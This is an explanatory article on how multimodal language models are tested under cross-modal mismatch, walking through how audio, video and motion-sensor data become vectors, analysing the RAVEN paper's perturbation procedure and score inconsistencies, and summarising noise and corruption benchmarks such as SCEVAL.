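# Stress-testing multimodal models under cross-modal mismatch: noise, temporal reversal, sensor jitter and swapped modalities

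## What is cross-modal mismatch, and how does a language model receive sound, video and motion data?

A multimodal language model takes in text and other kinds of input, such as sound, video or readings from motion sensors. Each kind of input is called a modality, or stream. Streams recorded together usually describe the same event, so a model can use one to resolve ambiguity in another. Cross-modal mismatch occurs when these streams disagree in content, order or timing. Researchers create it through perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input, such as reversing, shifting or replacing a stream, and then observe how the model's answers change.

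A person wearing a head-mounted camera and a wrist motion sensor sets a cup down on a kitchen counter while someone off camera talks. A user later asks a model whether the person put the cup down gently. *RAVEN* (Biswas, Khan and Islam, 2025) uses nearly the same question to motivate its question-answering model for audio, video and sensor data. The sound of the impact and the slowing of the hand help answer the question, while the video frames may mislead. The off-camera speech is irrelevant, even though the microphone recorded it correctly and at the right time, so the clip contains a small mismatch of content before any researcher alters it.

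### From recording to vectors

Cameras, microphones and motion sensors measure at very different rates. The research glasses used for the *Aria Everyday Activities Dataset* (2024) captured 20 colour frames a second, 48,000 sound samples a second on each of seven channels, and 800 or 1,000 motion readings a second, depending on the side of the glasses. A cup can hit the counter in the 50 milliseconds between two frames, leaving a click in the sound and a spike in the motion readings but no picture of the contact.

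A language model cannot use these measurements directly because it works on vectors, which are lists of numbers of one fixed length. For text, each vector represents a token, which is a word or part of a word. For every other stream, a separate neural network called an encoder condenses the raw measurements into a much shorter series of vectors.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how a recent model processes sound. The software resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second, then computes a mel-spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column covers a 25-millisecond window, and the windows start 10 milliseconds apart, so a second of sound produces 100 columns. The audio encoder shortens this series sixteenfold, so each vector covers about 160 milliseconds and the click of the cup falls within one or two vectors. In the previous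 model, which Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes, each vector covered 80 milliseconds.

The video encoder divides each sampled frame into small patches and produces vectors that describe them. For motion data, RAVEN uses LIMU-BERT, an encoder trained to fill in hidden stretches of unlabelled recordings.

The language model cannot yet use these vectors, because each encoder was trained separately and represents its input in its own way. A projection layer converts them into vectors the language model can use. The simplest kind computes h = Wz + b, where z is the encoder's vector, h is a vector of the length the language model requires, and W and b are numbers adjusted during training. RAVEN uses a two-layer network for sound and a convolutional network for video. The convolutional network also merges neighbouring patches and frames. Biswas and colleagues trained these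 projections with the encoders and language model frozen, using captions and transcripts as targets. After projection, a clip consists of 1,352 video vectors, 1,496 audio vectors and 120 motion-sensor vectors (about 4% of the total), each 3,584 numbers long.

The last step is to add the question, which many models do by putting everything into one sequence. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model in the Qwen family, cuts the timeline into chunks and orders them as V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂ and so on, so that the picture and sound of each interval are next to each other. The question's tokens go into the same sequence, and the language model's attention mechanism lets later vectors draw on earlier ones from any stream. Qwen3-Omni replaced the fixed chunks with position codes tied to absolute time. Qwen3.5-Omni adds written timestamps, in seconds, before each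 segment of video and at random intervals in the audio.

RAVEN takes another route and weights the vectors before the language model receives them. From the question it computes a relevance score α for every vector, with all the scores adding up to 1, and forms the sum

c = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α_L z_L,

where L is the number of vectors from all streams together. A vector with a score near zero barely contributes. For the question about the cup, training ought to push the weight towards the impact sound and the deceleration and away from the speech.

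Neither design includes a signal that a stream is damaged, so the model can detect a conflict between streams only from their content. A tester perturbs the recording before it enters the encoder, and the encoder turns hiss, a reversed clip or a soundtrack from another video into the same kind of vectors it produces for an intact recording. Timestamps don't help, because they come from the file. If the tester delays the soundtrack by two seconds, the late sound arrives with the time codes of the wrong frames.

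### What a motion sensor records

The wrist sensor in the example is an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip found in phones, watches and smart glasses. As Kok, Weygers and colleagues (2026), in *Inertial Human Motion Capture*, explain, it contains a gyroscope, which measures how fast the sensor turns about each of three axes, and an accelerometer, which measures specific force along the same axes. Many units add a magnetometer, a kind of compass. Specific force is acceleration with gravity mixed in:

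f = Rᵀ(a − g)

Here a is the sensor's acceleration, g is gravity, and Rᵀ rotates the result from the room's axes to the sensor's. An accelerometer lying still on a table therefore reads about 9.8 metres per second squared, not zero. A single reading is hard to interpret because it depends on both the movement (a) and the tilt of the device (R), and many combinations of the two give the same numbers.

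*SetCon* (2026), a paper on linking IMU data to language, gives an example of two postures that produce identical recordings. A sensor mounted upright on the hip of a standing person records the same data as the same sensor turned by 90 degrees and fixed to someone lying on their back, because in both cases gravity runs along the same axis of the device and nothing rotates. In practice, a model trained to ignore how the device is mounted labelled 76% of all sitting, standing and lying recordings across seven datasets as standing.

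Kok and colleagues note that an IMU reports the movement of the sensor, not of the body. *AnyMo* (2026), another model for motion data and language, is motivated by the same problem. During the same activity, a watch mostly records the arm, glasses record the head, and a phone in a pocket records the torso and legs, while quite different activities can produce similar signals. The purpose of a movement is even harder to infer from the data. For one recording in *SetCon*, a caption generated from the measured motion describes a deep forward bend, shifting weight and a turning torso, while the human narration says that the person was picking up a decorative item.

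A spike in data from a wrist sensor could come from a cup hitting a counter or a hand slapping it, and video and sound can help tell the two apart. Schulthess, Pleisch and colleagues (2026) built a time-code device for cameras because complex movements outdoors are often hard to identify from sensor data alone (*A Time-Synchronized Video Reference System for Data Analysis of Body-Attached Sensor Nodes*). But a model that relies on video and sound to interpret motion data can misread the motion when the streams don't match.

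### Weakened, mistimed and contradictory streams

Biswas and colleagues define cross-modal mismatch as a disruption of the semantic alignment between streams, and they list noise, missing data and desynchronization among its causes. This common usage covers situations that leave a model with very different evidence and are worth distinguishing.

Noise weakens evidence but need not produce a mismatch, although papers often classify it as one. If a tester adds hiss to the soundtrack, the cup still lands at the same moment in every stream, but the click is harder to hear. Sensor jitter, in the sense of small random errors in the measured values, has the same effect. Noise can produce a mismatch when it adds content of its own (recorded traffic laid over the kitchen scene may suggest a street), or when it is so severe that an encoder represents it as some other event. In everyday recordings,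 wind across a microphone, a dim room or a smeared lens can weaken the evidence. Motion sensor readings become less reliable when skin and muscle shift under the strap, and Kok and colleagues note that steel in buildings distorts magnetometer readings in practically every indoor setting.

In a second kind of mismatch, the content of each stream is intact but its order or timing is wrong. Desynchronization shifts one stream against another, so the cup lands in silence and the clink comes two seconds later. Temporal reversal plays a stream backwards, so the cup rises from the counter into the hand. If the tester reverses sound and picture together, the two still match, but both run in the wrong order. Jitter can also belong here, because some authors use the word for random errors in when a sensor records its readings, rather than in the values it records.

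Timing faults arise mostly because every device keeps its own clock. In *Novel Approach To Synchronisation Of Wearable IMUs Based On Magnetometers* (2021), most sensor clocks were 76 to 100 milliseconds ahead of the reference computer after one hour, which is less than the time covered by a single audio vector in Qwen3.5-Omni. *EweAcT* (2026), a dataset of sheep behaviour, reports much faster drift, with offsets of several seconds between accelerometer and video after four to eight hours. How much drift matters depends on the task. Schulthess and colleagues wanted to match sensor readings to individual video frames, and calculated that their device could run for 543 seconds without a satellite time update before the error might reach half a frame at 30 frames a second. Outside of editing effects and software faults, almost no recording reaches a model backwards, so reversal is more a test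 of whether the model uses order than a simulation of daily use.

Contradictory content is the hardest case for a model to resolve. A modality swap replaces one stream with the corresponding stream from an unrelated example, so that the cup lands to the sound of a barking dog. Both streams are clean and in the right order, so cleaning or realigning them will not reconcile them. "What do you hear?" and "What do you see?" still have good answers, but half the evidence for "Did the cup land gently?" is missing.

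Recordings with unmatched sound and picture are common. In *VGGSounder*, Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) re-examined the test set of VGGSound, a standard collection of 15,446 ten-second clips, and found misaligned modalities in 48.43% of them, meaning that the labelled thing was audible but not visible, or the reverse. Background music, voice-over, still images or a mixture of these appeared in 40% of the clips. Not all of these mismatches are strictly contradictions. A radio playing out of view adds sound to a kitchen scene without contradicting the picture, while a dubbed soundtrack or a file paired with the wrong video may well contradict it. Both kinds matter to testers, because anyone who treats such clips as clean input already has mismatch in the baseline.

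### Missing streams

A missing stream differs from all of these because it gives the model no evidence to misread. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists failed sensors, incomplete data collection, privacy rules and system limits as causes. Its notation replaces the absent input with a special symbol, which an engineer can implement as a mask token, a stream of zeros, or a learned vector that marks the input as absent. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recognizing emotion from text, sound and video, also separates robustness within a stream, when input is noisy or has gaps, from robustness across streams, when a whole stream is missing.

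In practice this distinction is not always clear, because many testers "remove" sound by substituting silence. The encoder still turns a silent track into ordinary vectors, much like those of a quiet room. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) did this in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* and then asked models which class of sound the clip contained. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still gave the original label for 46.6% of clips and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for 59.2%, evidently by guessing from the picture. Chen and colleagues rightly call the setting ill-posed, but the result shows that a model can give a "correct" answer without using the stream that the question is about.

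A missing input can also hurt a model's performance more than the lost information would suggest. Sui and colleagues compared 27 combinations of text-and-image classifier and dataset. In 26 of them, a model trained on both text and images but then given only text did worse than a model trained on text alone. Their classifiers are simpler than today's omni-modal models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

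### Accuracy drop

The usual measure of damage is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on perturbed inputs, in percentage points. For 100 questions:

- Clean clips: 80 correct answers, so accuracy is 80%.
- Noisy clips: 68 correct answers, so accuracy is 68% and the drop is 80 − 68 = 12 points.

Sui and colleagues calculate their "missing-modality gap" with the same subtraction but use F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Removing the image lowered their models' F1 by 4.74 points on average, with drops ranging from 0.08 to 20.29 points.

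The drop is a net figure. A 12-point drop may mean that 12 answers went from right to wrong, or that 20 did while 8 others went from wrong to right. Calculating it also assumes that the reference answer, the one that counts as correct, is still correct after the perturbation. This is a safe assumption when mild hiss is added to the cup clip. But if the video is reversed and the question is "Did the person put the cup down or pick it up?", a model that describes exactly what the frames show will be marked wrong.

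## How does the RAVEN test create mismatched inputs, and what did it find?

RAVEN loses almost no accuracy in its own mismatch test. On MUSIC-QA, a question set about filmed musical performances, Biswas and colleagues report 69.8% accuracy on clean inputs and 69.2% on perturbed ones. Video-LLaMA2, an earlier audio-video model, falls from 66.3% to 44.7%. The meaning of this gap depends on how the inputs were perturbed, which the paper only partly describes.

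### How Algorithm 1 perturbs an example

The paper's appendix gives the procedure as Algorithm 1, which treats the audio, video and motion-sensor data of an example separately. For each stream, a coin toss decides whether the stream is up for perturbation at all. If it is, the algorithm draws one operation at random from a list:

- Audio: add noise, reverse, replace with audio from an unrelated example, or leave unchanged.
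- Video: the same four options.
- Sensor data: add jitter, replace with data from an unrelated example, or leave unchanged.

Jitter here seems to mean random errors in the sensor's values, not in its timing. Because every list includes "leave unchanged", a stream selected by the coin toss can still be left intact.

The pseudocode gives no probabilities. If the coin is fair and all operations on a list are equally likely, an audio track stays clean with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, and noise, reversal and replacement each have a probability of 1/8. The same goes for video. The sensor list is shorter, so sensor data stay clean with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, while jitter and replacement have a probability of 1/6 each. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

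- All three streams stay clean: 5/8 × 5/8 × 2/3 = 25/96, or 26%.
- At least one stream comes from another example: 1 − (7/8 × 7/8 × 5/6) = 139/384, or 36%.

Most benchmarks in the test have no sensor data. With audio and video alone, 25/64 of the examples (39%) stay clean and 15/64 (23%) contain at least one swap. In one example out of 64, the algorithm replaces both streams, so the model has to answer a question about a recording without receiving any of it.

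The paper's main text lists slightly different perturbations from the appendix. Video undergoes frame jitter, dropout or reversal, sensor data receive Gaussian noise scaled to their own variance, and only audio can be replaced. With the same probabilities, 1/8 of audio-video examples would contain a replacement, instead of 15/64. The main text describes training, whereas the appendix presents its algorithm as a way to evaluate robustness, so the two lists may apply to different phases. But the main text refers to the appendix for details, which suggests a single procedure. Neither list includes shifting a stream in time, although Biswas and colleagues name desynchronization as a cause of mismatch.

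### How clean examples dilute a drop

Examples that stay clean pull the measured drop towards zero. If a share p of the test examples is clean, and the model does as well on those as it normally would, then

measured drop = (1 − p) × drop on the altered examples

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on clean examples and 50% on altered ones. With p = 25/64, its test score is 25/64 × 70 + 39/64 × 50 = 57.8%, so the 20-point loss on altered examples lowers the overall score by 12.2 points.

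Harmless perturbations dilute the effect of harmful ones in the same way. Suppose noise and reversal don't affect a model, but its score falls from 70% to 30% whenever a stream comes from another example. It would lose 40 × 15/64 = 9.4 points overall. A second model that also starts at 70% but loses 15.4 points on every altered example, whatever the alteration, would get the same pooled score, although it lacks the first model's serious weakness with swapped streams.

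If both models faced the same mix, dilution does not explain why RAVEN's score falls so much less than Video-LLaMA2's. Multiplying the drops on MUSIC-QA by 64/39 to correct for dilution raises RAVEN's from 0.6 points to 1.0 and Video-LLaMA2's from 21.6 to 35.4.

### The AVS-QA dataset

AVS-QA is the only benchmark in the test with sensor data. Biswas and colleagues built it from two collections of first-person video, Ego4D and EPIC-Kitchens-100. It has about 300,000 question-answer pairs, including a test set of 58,000.

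Software first described the recordings in text, including captions of the frames, names and positions of objects, a summary of the sound, and statistics such as the mean and skewness of the motion readings over 15 seconds. A language model used this text and a human description of the activity to generate 387,000 question-answer pairs, with open-ended, closed, multiple-choice and true/false questions. A second model discarded pairs that the evidence did not support, leaving about 340,000. Five more models rated the remaining pairs for qualities such as answerability and specificity, and filtering by these ratings removed another 40,000.

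Two people checked a random sample of 300 pairs. Both rated 81% of the pairs as good, and 12% got a good rating from neither. The models had rejected a similar share (11.76%), which Biswas and colleagues interpret as strong agreement between people and models. But similar rates do not show that people and models would reject the same pairs. If the sample came from the finished dataset, as the paper indicates, the 12% is better read as the share of poor questions left after filtering.

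How the questions were written also affects how much a mismatch can change the score. A question written from a caption may need only the picture, in which case a wrong soundtrack removes no evidence needed to answer it. The second model was meant to balance questions that need one stream with questions that need several, but the paper does not report separate results for the two kinds.

GPT-3.5-turbo grades each answer against the reference answer. For AVS-QA, the paper reports completeness, coherence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, plus their average.

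### How RAVEN weights its inputs and learns to do so

The relevance scores by which RAVEN weights its input vectors come from a module called QuART. It first applies attention between the question and all 2,968 vectors, which yields a summary M. It then multiplies M by a learned matrix W^R and converts the result into the scores:

α = softmax(M W^R)

In ordinary attention, a vector's weight depends on its similarity to the question. The extra matrix should let RAVEN give a low weight to a vector that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it, such as one from off-camera speech that mentions a cup.

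W^R has one column for each position in the input, so the content of a vector affects its own score only through M. A replacement soundtrack fills the same positions as the original, so QuART can reduce the soundtrack's weight only if the swap changes M in a way that the module learned to use during training.

Biswas and colleagues trained RAVEN in three stages. They first trained the projection layers to match each stream with text. In the second stage, they trained QuART from scratch and adapted the language model, using 403,000 question-answer pairs from AVS-QA and four audio-visual datasets. In the third, they continued training on 510,000 pairs whose inputs the perturbation procedure had altered, so RAVEN had already trained on the kinds of damage that appear in the test.

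The third stage also adds a term to the training loss, λ Σ α log α, which the paper describes as a way to concentrate the weights on a few vectors. As printed, minimizing this term spreads the weights out instead, because the sum is 0 when one vector has all the weight and about −8 when all 2,968 have equal weight. The printed formula is most likely missing a minus sign.

This small term has a surprisingly large effect in the ablation, which compares versions of the model with parts removed or changed. After two stages of training, RAVEN averages 0.49 on AVS-QA. A third stage without the term lowers the average to 0.35. A third stage with the term at λ = 0.001 raises it to 0.78, even though the term can change the loss by at most 0.008 at that setting. With λ = 1, the average is 0.30. On this evidence, training on perturbed inputs made the model worse unless the loss included the extra term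 at a suitable strength.

### Scores on clean and perturbed inputs

The mismatch test covers MUSIC-QA, AVS-QA, AVSD (dialogue about audio-visual scenes), MSVD-QA (open-ended questions about video clips) and ActivityNet-QA (questions about videos of human activities). Each cell in the table gives the score on clean inputs first and the score under mismatch second. The clean scores for RAVEN after two stages come from the ablation.

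| Model | AVSD | MUSIC-QA | MSVD-QA | ActivityNet-QA | AVS-QA (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 26.1 → 12.2 | 33.7 → 13.8 | 46.7 → 21.8 | 11.2 → 7.9 | 0.43 → 0.26 |
| Macaw-LLM | 34.3 → 18.1 | 31.8 → 14.5 | 42.1 → 22.2 | 14.5 → 10.6 | 0.39 → 0.17 |
| AV-LLM | 52.6 → 24.7 | 45.2 → 22.1 | 67.3 → 49.8 | 47.2 → 26.8 | – |
| Video-LLaMA | 36.7 → 17.9 | 36.6 → 24.6 | 51.6 → 31.5 | 12.4 → 25.3 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
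| AVicuna | 53.1 → 34.1 | 49.6 → 31.3 | 70.2 → 51.7 | 53.0 → 31.9 | – |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 50.6 → 43.2 | 66.3 → 44.7 | – → 52.1 | – → 29.7 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| RAVEN, two stages | 48.7 → 51.9 | 57.7 → 63.7 | 63.9 → 66.4 | 51.2 → 52.6 | 0.49 → 0.68 |
| RAVEN, three stages | 55.1 → 54.9 | 69.8 → 69.2 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 57.6 → 57.2 | 0.78 → 0.75 |

The fully trained RAVEN loses between 0.2 and 0.6 points on the four audio-video benchmarks. On AVS-QA, it also receives sensor data, while the other models receive only audio and video. This accounts for part of its lead, since its clean score is 0.78 with sensor data and 0.67 without it.

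The paper's abstract gives RAVEN's advantage under corruption as 50.23%. This matches the average of RAVEN's relative leads over the best earlier model on each audio-video benchmark (27%, 55%, 40% and 79%). The figure therefore compares scores on perturbed inputs and includes any lead RAVEN already had on clean ones, so it does not mean that RAVEN's accuracy drop is half as large.

Every mismatch score combines results from all the perturbations. The paper does not give the noise levels, the share of test examples that received each operation, or the number that stayed clean. It does not state whether every model received the same altered files. It also does not name the source of the "environmental" noise that the appendix mentions as an alternative to Gaussian noise.

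The scores suggest that the test mix differed from what uniform draws would produce. Macaw-LLM's completeness score on AVS-QA is 0.38 on clean inputs and 0.11 under mismatch. If 25/64 of the test examples had stayed clean, the score under mismatch should have been at least about 0.38 × 25/64 = 0.148, even if every other answer had scored zero. The test may have contained fewer clean examples, or the two scores may come from different questions or grading conditions.

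Differences in evaluation almost certainly affect other rows of the table. Asterisks in the paper mark only two of the earlier models' clean scores as the team's own reproductions, both for Video-LLaMA2 (on AVSD and MUSIC-QA). Many of the others seem to come from previous publications. For example, *VideoLLaMA 2* (2024), which introduced that model, lists the same 51.6% and 12.4% for the original Video-LLaMA on MSVD-QA and ActivityNet-QA. The scores under mismatch must be new, because the test is new. Comparing clean and mismatched scores can therefore mix two evaluation set-ups, which would explain how Video-LLaMA's accuracy on ActivityNet-QA could double with damaged inputs.

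Set-ups differ partly in which version of the grading model they use. In *FreeVA*, Wu (2024) found that changes to GPT-3.5 over time strongly affect scores on video question-answering benchmarks. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) also reports large shifts in absolute scores between versions, although the ranking of models stayed consistent when the same version graded all of them. For this reason, *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5* (2025) warns against comparing its results with earlier work that used a different or unknown version. Biswas and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

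The ranking of models under mismatch is thus more trustworthy than most of the drops in score. Video-LLaMA2's 21.6-point drop on MUSIC-QA is one of the more reliable, because the same team measured both the clean and mismatched scores. But the team's clean score of 66.3% is well below the 79.2% that *VideoLLaMA 2* reports on the same benchmark.

### Why does RAVEN lose only half a point on MSVD-QA?

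RAVEN's accuracy on MSVD-QA falls from 73.3% to 72.8%. Under uniform draws, Algorithm 1 would replace one video in eight. Suppose, for illustration, that RAVEN could answer 30% of the questions without the right video. Replacement alone should then lower accuracy by (73.3 − 30)/8 = 5.4 points, about eleven times the reported drop, and noise and reversal should only add to that.

The puzzle does not depend on the 30% figure. To lose just 0.5 points, RAVEN would have to answer 73.3 − 8 × 0.5 = 69.3% of the questions correctly when it sees the wrong video. Yet in a separate experiment in the EMNLP version of the paper, its accuracy fell to 50.7% when it received random rather than evenly spaced frames of the right video. If a wrong video is no more useful than random frames of the right one, the expected drop is at least (73.3 − 50.7)/8 = 2.8 points. If the test has fewer clean examples, as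 the Macaw-LLM score suggests, it probably replaces more videos, which would make the expected drop even larger.

There is an innocent explanation. The test may have used the list in the main text, which never replaces the video. In that case a tiny drop is plausible, because MSVD-QA requires little information about order or motion. Wu reached 68.9% on it with an image model that had no video training and saw a single frame of each clip. Reversing a clip or dropping some of its frames would usually leave enough for such questions. (The same result makes RAVEN's trouble with random frames hard to understand, so the 2.8-point estimate needs some caution too.)

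But this explanation makes the other models' results harder to understand. AVicuna falls from 70.2% to 51.7% on MSVD-QA. Video-LLaMA2 scores 52.1% under mismatch, while *VideoLLaMA 2* reports between 70.9% and 71.7% for its 7-billion-parameter versions on clean inputs. Both would have lost nearly 20 points on questions about visible content without being given a wrong video. Unrelated sound may have caused wrong answers, or strong video noise may have lowered their scores more than RAVEN's. Differences in grading or frame selection could also explain part of the loss. Scores for each perturbation would distinguish these possibilities.

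### Why does an earlier version score higher on damaged inputs?

The second puzzle is that RAVEN, after two stages of training and before it has seen any perturbed inputs, scores higher under mismatch than in the ablation. It averages 0.68 on AVS-QA under mismatch and 0.49 in the ablation, and it scores 1.4 to 6.0 points higher under mismatch on all four audio-video benchmarks. The ablation seems to use clean inputs, because its scores for the fully trained model are identical to the clean scores elsewhere in the paper. Mismatch can occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it should not improve a model on five benchmarks at once.

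The figures are unchanged between the preprint by Biswas and colleagues and the EMNLP version, but they could still be compatible. The two results may come from different training runs, with the ablation using less data or fewer steps per variant to save computing time (full training took about 120 hours on four A100 processors). They may also come from different subsets of the questions or different versions of the grading model.

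The paper describes the second stage in two conflicting ways, which leaves another possibility open. In one passage, QuART learns its relevance weights during this stage, but in another, the weighting is off until the third. The ablation includes a version matching each description, but they average 0.49 and 0.44 on AVS-QA, so neither explains the 0.68. The released code and model files might show which version the mismatch test used.

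Whether the clean and mismatched scores are comparable matters for the claim that the third stage makes RAVEN robust. Under mismatch, this stage adds 3.0 to 6.4 points on the audio-video benchmarks. In the ablation on clean inputs, it adds 6.4 to 12.1 points, more than under mismatch on every benchmark. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the third stage improved the model generally and did not specifically reduce its sensitivity to mismatch. If they are not, the two-stage model's accuracy drop under mismatch is unknown, so there is no baseline for measuring a gain in robustness.

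In either case, perturbed training cannot account for most of RAVEN's lead. After only two training stages, RAVEN scores 63.7% on MUSIC-QA under mismatch, 19 points above Video-LLaMA2. Biswas and colleagues credit QuART's weighting of the inputs, but every version of RAVEN in the mismatch test includes QuART. They compare it with alternatives only on clean inputs, where ordinary attention scores 23.6% on MUSIC-QA and QuART scores 69.8%. The paper's five scores for Q-Former, another method of selecting relevant vectors, are identical to those for Video-LLaMA, so that comparison seems to be between two complete models with different encoders, language models and training data. Testing RAVEN on mismatched inputs with QuART removed and everything else unchanged would show how much the weighting contributes.

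## What happens when noise or other damage is added to one stream?

RAVEN's mismatch scores combine noise with reversal and swapped streams, so they don't isolate the effect of noise. Other researchers have damaged one stream at a time, and their results depend heavily on the kind of damage. Strong noise in the picture often lowers a model's accuracy by more than 10 points, while blurred pictures or clipped sound may have almost no effect.

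### How testers measure noise

The simplest artificial noise is additive Gaussian noise. The tester adds a random number to every sample of a recording:

y = x + n, with n ~ N(0, σ²)

Here x is the original sample, and n is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise sounds like a steady hiss in a soundtrack and looks like grain in a picture.

A hiss that drowns a whisper is barely noticeable behind a shout. Audio testers therefore usually state the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels:

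SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

P stands for power, the average of the squared sample values. Suppose the recording of the cup on the kitchen counter has a power of 0.01 and the tester wants an SNR of 10 decibels. The noise must have a tenth of the recording's power, or 0.001, so σ is √0.001, about 0.032. A lower SNR means a higher severity, since σ would be 0.01 at 20 decibels and 0.1 at 0 decibels, where the noise is as powerful as the recording.

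The ratio describes the whole clip, but a question may depend on a small part of it. If most of the power comes from off-camera speech, the click of the cup might have a power of only 0.0001 while it lasts. In the 10-decibel version, the click has a tenth of the noise's power, which is a local SNR of −10 decibels. A model could still follow the speech but have little chance of hearing the cup, so two questions about the same clip can differ greatly in difficulty at the same nominal severity.

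For pictures, testers usually state σ directly. On the common scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), noise with σ = 90 turns about 16% of mid-grey pixels completely black or white.

Environmental noise is a recording of real sounds, such as rain, traffic or a crowd, which the tester scales to the chosen SNR and adds to the soundtrack. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) created most of its audio damage this way. Two noises with the same SNR can do very different harm, because Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, while crowd noise concentrates it in the frequencies of speech and may add intelligible words.

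Other operations remove information instead of adding noise. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which erases edges and fine detail but keeps large shapes and colours. Muting sets a stretch of sound to zero, so its effect depends on whether the click falls inside that stretch. Clipping limits samples to a threshold, which flattens loud peaks but may leave a quiet recording unchanged.

### Damaged sound and damaged pictures

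Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, compared damage to the two streams on a large scale. They applied 15 kinds of damage to the picture (noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as heavy compression) and six kinds of noise to the sound. The models classified clips from Kinetics50 (50 human actions) and VGGSound (309 kinds of event). Zhao and colleagues tested two multimodal language models, Video-LLaMA2 (version 2.1) and VITA-1.5, both as released and after fine-tuning on each dataset. For comparison, they included CAV-MAE, a much smaller audio-visual classifier without a language model.

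The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all kinds of damage to the stream in question.

| Model | Kinetics50, clean | Sound damaged | Picture damaged | VGGSound, clean | Sound damaged | Picture damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 82.3 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 25.6 | 56.0 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 39.5 | 59.3 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| Video-LLaMA2, fine-tuned | 78.9 | 75.4 | 44.4 | 63.1 | 44.5 | 51.8 |
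| VITA-1.5 | 70.5 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 29.8 | 31.3 | 12.8 |
| VITA-1.5, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 83.3 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 41.4 | 17.4 |

On Kinetics50, picture damage lowers the language models' accuracy by 34 to 40 points, while sound damage lowers it by at most 3.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on vision because vision dominates their training. Their single-stream tests support this idea. With sound alone, the language models classify only 8% to 17% of the Kinetics50 clips correctly, while CAV-MAE classifies 46% correctly.

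Part of the difference comes from the task, because human actions are easier to see than to hear. On VGGSound, where the sound is more informative, the fine-tuned Video-LLaMA2 loses 18.6 points when the sound is damaged and 11.3 when the pictures are. The low scores on sound alone could also point to a worse fault than over-reliance on the picture, which is that the model extracts little from the soundtrack and so has only the picture to use.

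Speech recognition models show the opposite preference, favouring sound. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) estimated how much sound and lip movements each contributed to the output of six models. As the noise increased, the models relied more on lip movements, but they still relied heavily on the sound even when it was severely degraded. A model's preferred stream seems to reflect what its task and training rewarded, and damaging that stream does not reliably make the model stop using it.

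VITA-1.5 does better with damaged sound than with clean sound in three of the four comparisons, and its accuracy on Kinetics50 rises from 70.5% to 77.5% when the sound is removed altogether. This may be because it sometimes mistakes speech for instructions. In one clip, a man talks while he opens and closes a drawer, and the model, asked to name the event, replies "OK, how can I help you?" Noise that covers speech would prevent some of these mistakes, so a higher score under noise can indicate a problem with how the model handles clean input.

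Comparing scores with damaged sound and with no sound also shows whether a model still gets anything useful from a noisy soundtrack. Video-LLaMA2 without fine-tuning scores 49.1% on VGGSound in both cases. The fine-tuned version does worse with damaged sound than with none, scoring 44.5% instead of 49.1%, and its score falls to 35.0% when the added noise is thunder.

Averaging over 15 kinds of picture damage hides even larger differences between them. On Kinetics50, the fine-tuned Video-LLaMA2 scores 26.6% under Gaussian noise and 67.0% when only the brightness changes.

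### SCEVAL: fourteen operations at four severities

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on questions that require more than naming an event. Their test, SCEVAL, has 273 multiple-choice questions with pictures or video, sound and text: 100 from Social-IQ (about social situations), 77 from OmniBench and 96 from VALOR. The 14 models are six versions of Gemini, from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, and eight open or openly accessible systems such as Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Every model received the same still frames, at most eight per clip, instead of the full video.

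Kang and colleagues applied 14 operations, each at severities 10, 30, 50 and 70. For operations with a random element, such as which stretch to mute, they averaged over up to three random versions. Annotators then reviewed 19,944 damaged pictures and soundtracks and discarded the 19.5% they could no longer interpret.

The next table shows the mean drops across the 14 models at severity 70, calculated from the scores that Kang and colleagues report for each model.

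| Operation | Setting at severity 70 | Mean accuracy drop (points) | Versions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual noise | σ = 90 | 11.4 | 2.4% |
| Occlusion | 70% of the picture covered | 3.0 | 82.7% |
| Motion blur | kernel length 35 | 2.4 | 11.2% |
| Overexposure | brightness doubled | 1.5 | 8.3% |
| Darkening | brightness reduced to 30% | 1.3 | 51.6% |
| Defocus blur | radius 13 | 1.2 | 8.7% |
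| Lower resolution | scaled to 30% | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| Muting | 70% of the sound | 7.5 | 55.6% |
| Removing a segment | 70% of the sound | 7.2 | 47.5% |
| Clipping ("distortion") | threshold 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.7% |
| Dropped words | 70% of words | 11.3 | not filtered |
| Shuffled words | window of 8 | 11.2 | not filtered |
| Typing errors | 70% of characters | 6.5 | not filtered |
| Broken sentences | 70% setting | 6.1 | not filtered |

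Visual noise does by far the most harm among the operations on pictures and sound, although annotators could still interpret nearly all the noisy pictures. People who answered the same questions lost much less accuracy than the models. The harm grows steadily as the noise gets stronger. Gemini 3 Flash scores 81.0% on clean inputs, then 78.7%, 74.5%, 71.8% and 67.8% as σ rises from 15 to 90. A report that gives only one noise level could therefore make the same model look almost unaffected or quite fragile, depending on the level.

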